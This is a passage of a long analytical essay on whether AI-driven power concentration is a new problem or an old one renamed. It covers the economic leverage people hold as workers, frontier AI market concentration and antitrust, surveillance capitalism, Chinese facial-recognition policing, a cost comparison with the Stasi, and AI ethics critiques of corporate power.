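The argument rests on two historical claims: that institutions serve people because they need them, and that this need gives people leverage. The evidence for both is suggestive, but wars, religious ideas and campaigns for equality also contributed to the spread of rights, and historians cannot test what would have happened without one of these causes. Kulveit and colleagues state the case most strongly in their summary, writing that institutions have reliably served human interests "only because" they needed human participation. The argument does not depend on the word "only", because if this need was one of several reasons institutions served people, AI would still remove it, though what happened next would be less certain.

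The other two premises are forecasts, one about technological progress and one about competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Without it, people keep some of their roles. The forecast about competition is easier to believe, since competition has pushed firms to replace workers with machines for centuries. Duvenaud expects the pressure to be social as well as financial. Once machines are better at surgery, he says, putting a human surgeon in charge will look like letting a child operate on Take Your Kid to Work Day.

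A government that no longer needs its people's work does not thereby gain a reason to neglect them, just as a hospital that replaces its surgeons has no particular reason to want their pensions abolished. Competition with other governments would push it to neglect them only if looking after them put it at a real disadvantage, and in a much richer economy the cost might be trivial. Mohseni agrees that growth would make people cheap to keep, but replies that the low cost gives an indifferent party no reason to keep them.

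Only the forecast that AI will replace people makes the problem new. Elites have always resisted sharing power, and competition has always favoured cheaper ways of working. But earlier tools still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a calculator needs somebody who knows what to calculate. If AI also left essential work to large numbers of people, critics who call this argument an old problem renamed would be right.

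Many outcomes are possible between these two. If AI replaced most people but not all, those who remained would become more important, like the last doctor in Schneier and Sanders's example. Mohseni computes a case in which a small group controls something that AI depends on. That group stays as well off as before until AI is nearly independent, but everyone else starts much earlier to need AI to care about them. Most people could therefore lose their leverage long before AI could do everything, leaving power with a minority of people.

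### Rights without leverage

Rich democracies support children, pensioners and people too ill to work, and pay for their education and medical care, even though none of these groups can strike. In an interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi pointed out that unemployed and retired people keep the vote, and suggested that societies have come to value everyone's say for its own sake. Hadshar agreed that ideas matter but didn't want to rely on them. She said that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and that AI could change people's beliefs quickly and in strange directions. The head of an AI company who took over the world might give everyone the vote out of conviction, but Hadshar would rather not take that chance.

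Defenders of the dependence argument can also reply that people with leverage protect people without it. Children have parents who work and vote. Most workers have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. If this is why pensioners do well, we can infer little from their example about a world where nobody has leverage, because the workers who protect them would have lost theirs too.

This argument is plausible but very hard to test, because every existing society depends on people's work, and nearly every protected group has ties to the people who do it. Foreigners may be the best comparison. The world's poorest people have no vote in rich countries and little leverage over them, and Hadshar notes that rich countries send them a minuscule share of their wealth, although preventing starvation would cost fairly little. The aid shows that concern for people without leverage is real,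 but they receive much less than citizens do. The comparison is imperfect because citizens have votes as well as jobs.

The reply also includes a concession that people sometimes protect those who have nothing to bargain with. Parents, for example, look after children who have no labor to withhold. A small group in power might likewise protect everyone else, who would then depend, as children do, on the goodwill of people they could not replace.

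Some writers have more faith in formal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, holds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political. Law does have some force of its own, because officials obey rulings they dislike when they expect other officials to enforce them, and even the very rich need property law to protect them from one another. But somebody has to carry out a court order. Mohseni argues that if laws still bind the powerful after people have lost their leverage, everything depends on what the enforcer cares about, and the enforcer may be an AI system.

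A legal right can also become impractical to use. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps full legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, but doesn't dare switch it off because the organisation has no workable alternative. They recommend keeping independent fallback systems and human expertise so that the organisation can still switch the system off.

People would probably keep the vote for a while as their work, and the leverage it gives them, mattered less and less. Mohseni thinks that period is the time to secure binding commitments, because later ones would reflect AI's greater bargaining power. Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. She imagines elections in which candidates compete to offer the best handouts while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Qureshi suggested that the danger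 might grow with time, since the first generation in power might go on sharing out of habit and a later one might ask why it should. Hadshar shared the worry about slow erosion, but given what the wealthiest countries spend on aid, she wasn't sure how much they cared about the poor to begin with.

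## Market power from platform monopoly to frontier AI

The oligarchs Hadshar imagines would have to gain power before they could decide a country's foreign policy, and the most obvious way for an AI company to gain power is to dominate its market. A few internet companies have come to dominate theirs in the past twenty-five years. If frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the few firms that build them) is becoming concentrated for the same reasons, critics who say these risks are old political problems renamed have a strong case, at least about markets.

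### How platforms became dominant

A digital platform brings groups of people together, such as the buyers and sellers on Amazon. Its main advantage is usually a network effect, meaning each new user makes the service more valuable to the others. Shoppers go to Amazon because so many sellers are there, and sellers go because of the shoppers, so a new marketplace struggles to attract either group. Data feedback works similarly. A search engine with more users collects more data on which results people click, which improves its results and attracts more users.

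The owner of a marketplace also makes its rules. Amazon ranks other sellers' products, sees which ones sell and can offer its own versions. A large platform can also buy rivals while they are still small, as Facebook did with Instagram in 2012.

In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), the legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that American antitrust law had missed much of the market power of platforms such as Amazon because courts and regulators focused mainly on consumer prices. Amazon kept prices low and for years made little profit. Khan argued that its investors were paying for growth, and that Amazon could later use its size against businesses that had come to depend on it. One of her examples is Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, which turned down an approach from Amazon in 2009. Amazon then cut its prices for nappies and other baby products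 by up to 30%. Quidsi sold itself to Amazon the next year, and Amazon later scaled back the discounts. Parents paid less during the price war, so a regulator who looked only at prices would have seen no problem until after Amazon had bought its rival.

Defenders of the price test reply that competition should produce low prices, and that courts that punish low prices will often protect inefficient firms at their customers' expense. Khan's argument shows that low prices are weak evidence of healthy competition when investors are covering the losses, though not that every cheap product will lead to a monopoly. Investors have covered many such losses in AI.

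### Which causes carry over to AI

When OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. In their follow-up, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

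Korinek and Vipra still warn that AI could become a monopoly despite today's competition. Many platform markets also began with years of fierce, loss-making competition before a shake-out left one or a few survivors. It therefore makes sense to ask which of the forces behind those shake-outs exist in AI.

Frontier AI clearly has economies of scale, as platforms do. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and each use costs little by comparison. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and report that spending on computing for leading systems had roughly tripled every year. As the cost of entry rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. But the market may grow too, and in 2024 they couldn't tell whether it would grow faster than the cost of entry.

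So far, business spending on AI has kept up with the cost of developing it. Businesses spend $176.8 billion a year on using AI, while developers spend $102.5 billion a year on building models, according to *Global enterprise AI spending reaches $176.8 billion* (Yue, 2026). That Chinese news report takes its figures from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which contains estimates by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and investor in Anthropic. The $176.8 billion isn't profit, since running the models also costs money, but revenue on this scale can support more than one developer. The figures also show that a newcomer would have to raise a lot of money.

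AI developers' dependence on chips is mostly new. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. Google designs its own chips, and Amazon and Microsoft were working on theirs, but most developers had to buy from Nvidia. An AI company can therefore dominate its customers while depending heavily on a supplier.

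The practice of buying rivals continues in AI in a less visible form. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud computing provider. Microsoft also hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, another developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Regulators saw this as a possible takeover in disguise. These partnerships help young companies pay for computing power, but also give large technology companies a hold over potential competitors.

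Existing products give the older companies a further advantage, because Google can put its models into Gmail and Microsoft can put AI into Office. This is a familiar platform tactic, though it doesn't guarantee success. Menlo estimates that Google's share of business spending on direct access to language models fell from 21% to 9% in a year.

Network effects carry over least from platforms to frontier AI. A ChatGPT user gains little when another person joins, and Korinek and Vipra judge the effect "significantly smaller" than on platforms. They think user data helps improve models but isn't the main source of progress. That may be changing. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

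Switching between AI models is also fairly easy, at least for programmers. In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried it with a command he had written for any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and he only had to change the address and the model name. Leaving a social network is harder because users have to persuade their friends to leave too.

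### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Yue gives Menlo's latest shares of business spending on direct access to language models as 55% for Anthropic, 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. The calculation is:

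55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% can add at most 25 points, if a single firm has all of it. A year earlier, the three firms had 40%, 27% and 21%, for a total of 2,770 points, and the rest of the market could add at most 144. Their combined share rose from 88% to 95%, but the index rose by more than a third because it gives extra weight to the largest firm's growth. It went from roughly the score of a market with three or four equal firms to something closer to that of two or three.

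Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic, which it ranks first. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* also puts Anthropic first, reporting that it earned more than any competitor in July 2026 despite charging more, but the size of its lead is less certain.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as the market. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI had 53, Google 39 and Anthropic 18, so Anthropic trails both rivals here despite being far ahead in the other ranking. The three companies' shares contribute about 1,770 points to the concentration index, and the other 52 responses could add from almost nothing to about 1,000.

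Ownership also complicates the measurement of market concentration. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that, at the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products took 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's products, which also relied on OpenAI's models, took 30%. The two companies add 2,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index if they are counted as separate firms, and 4,761 if they are counted as one. Economists have to judge whether a partner with an exclusive contract is really a competitor before they can calculate the index.

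The best evidence for competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months.

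Open models may be more than three months behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Even a ten-month lead, though, is short for a company seeking a monopoly.

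According to Menlo, open-weight models rose from 11% to 19% of US companies' AI model use over the past year but fell from 6% to 4% of their spending on models, because they cost about a fifth as much as closed ones. The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which, as Interconnects puts it, leaves open models in perpetual catch-up.

Revenue is highly concentrated, but the technology spreads within months. A leading company can therefore charge a lot for what only its newest model can do, but not for long. This is a fairly ordinary kind of market power, and so far it has not removed any check on power that earlier monopolies left in place.

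However, free models don't necessarily give everyone power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that openness may do little to spread power if profiting from a model takes a lot of capital. For example, anyone can download Kimi, but few people can afford the computers to run a million copies of it.

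### Leads that compound and companies that own a workforce

The newer argument is that a small lead in AI might grow because AI helps to build AI. A lab whose researchers have better models develops the next model faster, and that model speeds up work on the one after. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop.

A three-month gap between AI labs might not stay harmless. Suppose a lab needs twelve months to build its next generation of models, and each generation halves the time needed to build the following one. The lab finishes generations at months 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 23.25. An equally able rival that starts three months later finishes its first two at months 15 and 21. The leader is ahead by three generations to two at month 21 and by five to two at month 23.25, though the rival is still three months behind.

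No lab could keep halving its development time forever, because experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is. Korinek and Vipra say the leader pulls away only if further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. The example also assumes the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the leader sells its best models, rivals can get part of the benefit by using them for their own research. The loop is therefore most dangerous when a company keeps its best models to itself. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading companies to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools.

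Raschka's figures show no steady widening so far. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. But a lag in days is a poor test for compounding, since it never changes in the example. Raschka also compares only public models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The public figures therefore can't confirm or rule out the forecast that leads will compound.

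The other addition is the size of the market an AI company could dominate. Korinek and Vipra write that if AI could do any cognitive work, the market for these models would be the entire economy. Platform owners make their money from other people's work. Amazon can take a large cut of its sellers' revenue, but not all of it, because it needs them to stay in business. A company whose models could do most jobs could sell an accounting firm access to an AI accountant, or it could offer accounting itself and keep the better model for its own use.

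Amazon already competes with the sellers on its platform, so a monopolist competing with its own customers isn't new. But any earlier monopolist that took over its customers' trades would have had to hire people to do the work, and their cooperation would have been a check on its power. That check would disappear if a company could do the work with AI systems it owned, and a regulator couldn't restore it by lowering the company's prices.

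The company could still depend on others for chips, electricity and legal permission to operate. Mohseni calls these chokepoints, and whoever controls one has leverage, as Nvidia does today. But Nvidia is another company, so its leverage does little to help the accountants.

### What antitrust law can reach

A lawsuit from September 2026 shows how awkwardly antitrust law fits these worries. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide, Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They say the companies made an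 illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't mind if a company slows down on its own. They would have to show that an agreement existed, and public praise for an essay isn't obviously one. But their theory of harm is orthodox. It covers product quality as well as price, as Khan wanted, but the injured party is still a customer who gets less AI for the money.

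Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work needn't wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By contrast, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

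For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts what the law should do about such agreements. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. One said that industries have often used safety as cover for rules that limit competition. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. Professional engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the court rejected that defence.

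Antitrust law can reach some of the ways AI companies might gain power. Regulators can block a merger or challenge an exclusive cloud contract, but they can do much less about a lead that grows inside a single company. American law doesn't forbid a monopoly that a firm wins by making a better product, and a lab that uses its own models to improve them may not have excluded any competitors. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on dominant platforms, but Korinek and Vipra note that a company must first meet the criteria for three years, and they doubt that this is quick enough for AI.

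Competition can also make other risks worse. Korinek and Vipra warn that it may tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and that open models would no longer be an acceptable remedy if they became dangerous enough. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to address through antitrust law, because competition helps cause it. In Davidson's story, about twenty leading companies compete and people still lose influence. Breaking one large AI company into five would make it harder for a small group to take control, but all five would still have reason to replace their workers.

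Antitrust law can even hinder people who want more leverage. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers and others whose work goes into AI models should bargain collectively over its use. That could create the kind of chokepoint Mohseni describes, if developers can't get equally good material elsewhere. But independent suppliers who agree on terms of sale can look like a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to make clear that such groups are legal.

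## Surveillance and control of personal data

Few people know what companies have recorded about their searches, purchases and movements, so they would struggle to bargain over it. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, coined the term "surveillance capitalism" for business built on collecting data about behaviour in order to predict and influence it. She published the idea about ten years before "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared. If her idea already covers what people now fear from AI-based monitoring, then critics who say AI risks are old problems renamed are right about personal data.

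### From search records to sales

Zuboff (2015), in *Big other*, took Google as her main example. Her account, which she expanded in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, has four steps:

1. A company records behaviour. Google collects what people search for, misspell and click on, and it has tracked the location of their phones.
2. The company keeps more data than the service needs. Some of the records improve the search engine, which benefits users. Zuboff calls the rest behavioural surplus, which she defines, in a passage that Jump Cut quotes, as "behavioral data available for uses beyond service improvement".
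3. The company turns the surplus into predictions and sells them. Google's paying customers are advertisers, who bid in an automatic auction for places beside the search results.
4. The company begins to shape behaviour, because a prediction is worth more if the company can help it come true.

In a hypothetical example, a shoe shop pays Google $2 each time someone clicks on its advert. If one viewer in 100 clicks, Google earns an average of 2 cents each time it shows the advert. If Google uses its records to choose viewers of whom three in 100 click, it earns 6 cents. If it then experiments with timing and wording until five in 100 click, it earns 10 cents. Google therefore has a financial incentive to change what people do as well as to know them better.

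Companies clearly record people's behaviour and sell predictions about it, but the evidence that they can control it is much weaker. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, counts Donald Trump's 2016 campaign among the achievements of "remote behavioral actuation", or remotely getting people to act. But Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, points out that Barack Obama's campaigns had pioneered this sort of targeting, sometimes with the same data scientists. Both men won, but that doesn't show that targeting caused their victories.

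Experiments are better evidence, and Zuboff cites several that Facebook ran. In one, Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) studied a message about voting that Facebook showed to about 61 million Americans on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures of friends who had voted than among people who saw no message. The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, which could decide a close election, although nearly everyone who saw it did what they would have done anyway.

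Companies can control behaviour much more reliably when they control a device. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, suggested that if a borrower stopped making car payments, the lender could remotely prevent the car from starting and find out where to collect it. This requires no insight into the borrower's psychology. It also replaces a person who once had to find the driver and take the keys, and who might have listened to an explanation.

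### Users who are neither staff nor customers

Zuboff anticipated much of the dependence argument. She wrote that the big twentieth-century corporation needed the population as both workers and customers, which over time led to steady jobs, rising wages and affordable goods. She illustrates this with Henry Ford's five-dollar day, a wage set in recognition that workers were also buyers. By contrast, most of Google's users are neither its employees nor its customers.

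Zuboff supports this by comparing company sizes. In 1990 the three largest Detroit carmakers had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees. In 2014 the three largest Silicon Valley companies had revenues of $247 billion and 137,000 employees. Revenue per employee was about $208,000 in Detroit and $1.8 million in Silicon Valley, without adjusting for inflation. Zuboff also cites Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that elites in nineteenth-century Britain risked their own fortunes if they suppressed popular demands, and adds that "Google bears no such risks."

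Critics who see these risks as old problems renamed can fairly point out that, a decade before Kulveit and colleagues made their case, Zuboff had described a company that needs people less. But that company still needs people to supply data and view adverts. Advertisers pay to reach people who have money to spend, and most of those people get it from wages. If everyone lost their jobs, predictions about what they might buy would be worth very little.

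Users therefore keep some leverage over Google, although they rarely use it. Leaving is hard because, as Zuboff says, most people regard these services as essential to taking part in society. When Facebook stopped working for a few hours in some American cities in 2014, many people rang the emergency services.

### Capitalism renamed

In *Capitalism's new clothes*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2019) accuses Zuboff of giving an old problem a new name. He separates her modest claim, that Google and Facebook collect data in ways that damage their users' autonomy, from her ambitious claim, that collecting data and modifying behaviour now drive a new economic order with its own laws. Morozov thinks she asserts the ambitious claim without proving it. Where she lacks evidence, he says, she relies on the circular explanation that surveillance capitalists collect data because surveillance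 capitalism demands it.

Morozov offers a simpler theory, in which technology companies, like all companies, pursue long-term profits by outgrowing competitors, pushing costs onto others and using political influence. They collect data where it helps. When Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, investors such as SoftBank kept funding it. He thinks they were paying for a chance to beat Uber's rivals, and that data mattered only as far as it served that end.

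Morozov also noted that his theory would still hold if digital companies moved from targeted advertising to cloud computing or AI, as much of the industry has since done. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) still describes AI development as the latest phase of surveillance capitalism, and attributes the valuations of companies such as OpenAI to the expected value of data about billions of people. But businesses already spend heavily on AI, mostly to get work done, which Morozov's theory explains more easily.

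Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), trace the problem back further. They call it data colonialism, because companies treat human life as a raw material free for the taking, much as colonisers treated other people's land. They compare terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out, in a language their listeners didn't understand, before taking their territory. They expect the data to lay the foundation for a new stage of capitalism, as colonial wealth did for industry. They say they are comparing colonialism's economic role, not its violence. Even so, the comparison is loose, because someone who loses land can no longer farm it, whereas someone whose search history is copied still has it but loses control over who knows about it.

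A critic can cite Zuboff to show that AI researchers have renamed surveillance capitalism, and then cite Morozov to show that Zuboff had renamed capitalism. Critics who look only at motives can nearly always find an older version of a risk. The pursuit of profit explains both why Ford raised wages and why Google gives away its search engine, but it left Ford's workers with much more to bargain with than Google's users. Morozov makes a strong case that companies have no new motive, but he doesn't refute Zuboff's observation that they need fewer people.

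Morozov's criticism of Zuboff is more useful on remedies. Zuboff proposes new individual rights and warns that breaking up the tech giants might only produce ten surveillance capitalists instead of two. Morozov objects that her theory shifts attention from how companies treat everyone they profit from to how they treat their users. He asks why we should worry more about Alexa listening to customers than about Amazon closely controlling the work of its warehouse staff.

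### Companies and governments as watchers

Companies usually watch people to make money from them, while a government may watch people to keep them obedient and can put them in prison. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* is mainly about companies. *Economies of Surveillance*, a review by a California Supreme Court justice and a law professor, argues that the book neglects the danger of governments taking control of commercial surveillance. The reviewers also doubt that surveillance capitalism is a radical break with the past.

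Zuboff deals with governments more directly in her 2022 article. She writes that the Chinese state has deliberately developed digital technology for authoritarian rule since at least 2010 and has exported it to dozens of countries, while Western democracies left digital technology to companies. Her greatest fear is that state and corporate surveillance will merge. Governments of every kind already depend on the big technology companies for data about whole populations. A law against targeted advertising would therefore do little to stop police from buying the same data.

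The people under surveillance can sometimes stop it. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* describes a fitness-tracking app that West Virginia introduced for teachers. Those who earned fewer than 3,000 points in a year would have paid an extra $25 a month and a larger share of their medical bills. Anger about the app helped set off a strike in 2018. The state made the scheme voluntary before the strike began and later dropped it. The state still needed its teachers in the classroom, even though the app gave it a lot of information about them.

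### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed evidence on what AI does for a government trying to prevent unrest. They asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether those purchases reduce later unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They then searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

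The police bought more software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the unrest that local weather could explain. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

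It is hard to tell whether facial recognition reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore examined how places responded to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. Where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone made no noticeable difference. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought didn't reduce unrest either, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not just from a modern or well-run local government.

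The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and it is statistically significant at the 5% level only when the researchers control for population. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats, though the results were similar for each type. Beraja and colleagues don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data end in 2020, before language models could read private messages cheaply.

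They also found that a year after police departments bought the technology, the departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This bears on the dependence argument because it is modest but direct evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to keep order. The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a contract that followed unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Commercial and state surveillance can therefore strengthen each other even when they remain separate.

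### The labour of watching East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how many people close surveillance used to take. The historian Jens Gieseke counts about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, and his colleague Helmut Müller-Enbergs estimates that they ran about 189,000 informers. Official statistics put the population at about 16.4 million, so there was one full-time staff member for every 180 inhabitants, and one staff member or informer for every 59.

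Suppose every officer had done nothing but read other people's messages, at 240 words a minute for seven hours a day. That is about 100,000 words each. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 100 words make roughly 133 tokens. Assume that a model costs $1 per million tokens, slightly less than the $1.25 that OpenAI charged for input to GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025, and ignore the small cost of its brief reports. Then:

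91,000 officers × 100,000 words = 9.1 billion words a day

9.1 billion words × 1.33 = 12.1 billion tokens a day

12,100 million tokens × $1 per million = $12,100 a day

Reading 555 words a day from everyone in the country would therefore cost about $4.4 million a year, or 27 cents per inhabitant. If we also assume that the officers each earned $30,000 a year in today's money, their wages would come to $2.7 billion. Even a model ten times as expensive would cost less than a fiftieth of that.

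The comparison covers only reading. Stasi officers also guarded buildings, checked passports and interrogated people, and informers reported conversations that nobody had written down. However, people now write down much more of what they would once have said aloud.

Checking the results would still take labour. If the model wrongly flagged just one innocent person in 100, it would produce 164,000 false suspects, nearly two for every Stasi officer. A government could hire people to investigate the suspects or punish them all without investigating. Its choice would depend partly on whether it needed the suspects.

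### Watching people nobody needs

East Germany needed its people, and it built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because so many of its workers were leaving for the West. Jailing 164,000 innocent people by mistake would have removed 1% of its population, many of them workers, and frightened others into trying to escape. A government whose machines did the work could make the same mistake with little harm to itself.

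Zuboff's concern differs from the newer one mainly because the companies she describes want to know and influence people who remain useful to them as consumers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that AI surveillance could allow authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. It classes this as a catastrophe from which societies could generally recover, and reserves "existential" for cases such as a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. Neither this warning nor the Chinese evidence shows that rulers will stop needing people's work, which is a separate forecast about the economy.

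Cheap monitoring could reduce people's leverage well before then. Workers have to talk to one another before they can bargain as a group. An employer or government that could read all their messages might find the organisers and dismiss or arrest them before anyone went on strike. The workers would still be needed as a group but would be much less able to act together. This could happen even if no company or government could control what people want.

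AI would also replace some of the people who carry out surveillance, who were a weak check on it. An informer could leave a friend's name out of a report, and an officer could lose a file. The fall in Chinese police hiring is a small step in this direction, although the remaining officers can still do such things.

Surveillance alone does not keep a government in power. In the autumn of 1989, the Stasi was close to its largest size and had informers throughout the opposition. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not intervene.

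## What AI ethics scholars had already said about power

Well before 2025, scholars of AI ethics, who study the harms AI does to people, objected that organisations were using AI to judge people who couldn't examine or challenge the judgement. East Germans faced a more severe version of this imbalance, since they couldn't read their Stasi files until after the state had collapsed. Several of the scholars went on to ask who owns AI and who pays for research on it. If they had already made the case about power concentration and disempowerment, then AI safety researchers have renamed a problem that a neighbouring field was already working on.

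### From fairness to power

An AI system can be fair and still leave all the power with the organisation that runs it. Suppose a housing agency uses software to rank applicants. Researchers might make the ranking more accurate or remove a racial bias, but the agency would still decide, and applicants might still be unable to contest its decisions. Kalluri (2020), in *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power*, wrote that AI researchers overwhelmingly work on giving accurate information to decision-makers, and that remarkably little research serves the people the data describe. She wanted those people to be able to investigate, influence or dismantle AI systems. She also noted that mainstream research was producing systems so expensive to train that they gave the powerful more power.

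The same year, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac published *Decolonial AI*, which compares the AI industry's treatment of poorer countries to colonial rule. Its examples include paying workers badly to label data for AI and testing new methods where legal protection is weak, as the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica did when it tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya.

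Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, followed the industry's supply chain from a lithium mine in Nevada to an Amazon warehouse. In an interview with Hao (2021), *Stop talking about AI ethics. It’s time to talk about power*, she said AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, because it comes from minerals, from "human bodies laboring" and from everything people write and photograph. She thought the field went wrong at the start by assuming that computers are like human brains.

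### Researchers who depend on the companies they study

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) also explained why such criticism is hard to sustain. Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few large companies, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. University researchers who wanted to work on this kind of AI needed the companies' money, computers or data, so critics came to rely on the organisations they were supposed to scrutinise. This gave the companies influence over which problems researchers worked on and what the public knows about AI.

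Whittaker probably understates the role of scientific advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a new technique. But Google researchers invented it, which supports her point about where the important work was happening.

In the dependence argument, people have leverage over companies that need their work. Whittaker describes the leverage companies have over people, because they can withdraw a grant, a job or access to a system. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. The companies' control is far from complete, though. Mohamed and Isaac wrote *Decolonial AI* while they worked at DeepMind, which Google owns.

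### Measuring the industry's ties to academics

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to find out how many academics take the tech industry's money. They listed 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and checked their websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted a grant or award at any point in a professor's career as direct funding. Their broader category of financial ties also included doctoral scholarships, consultancies and internships. Their percentages exclude professors who published too little information to classify.

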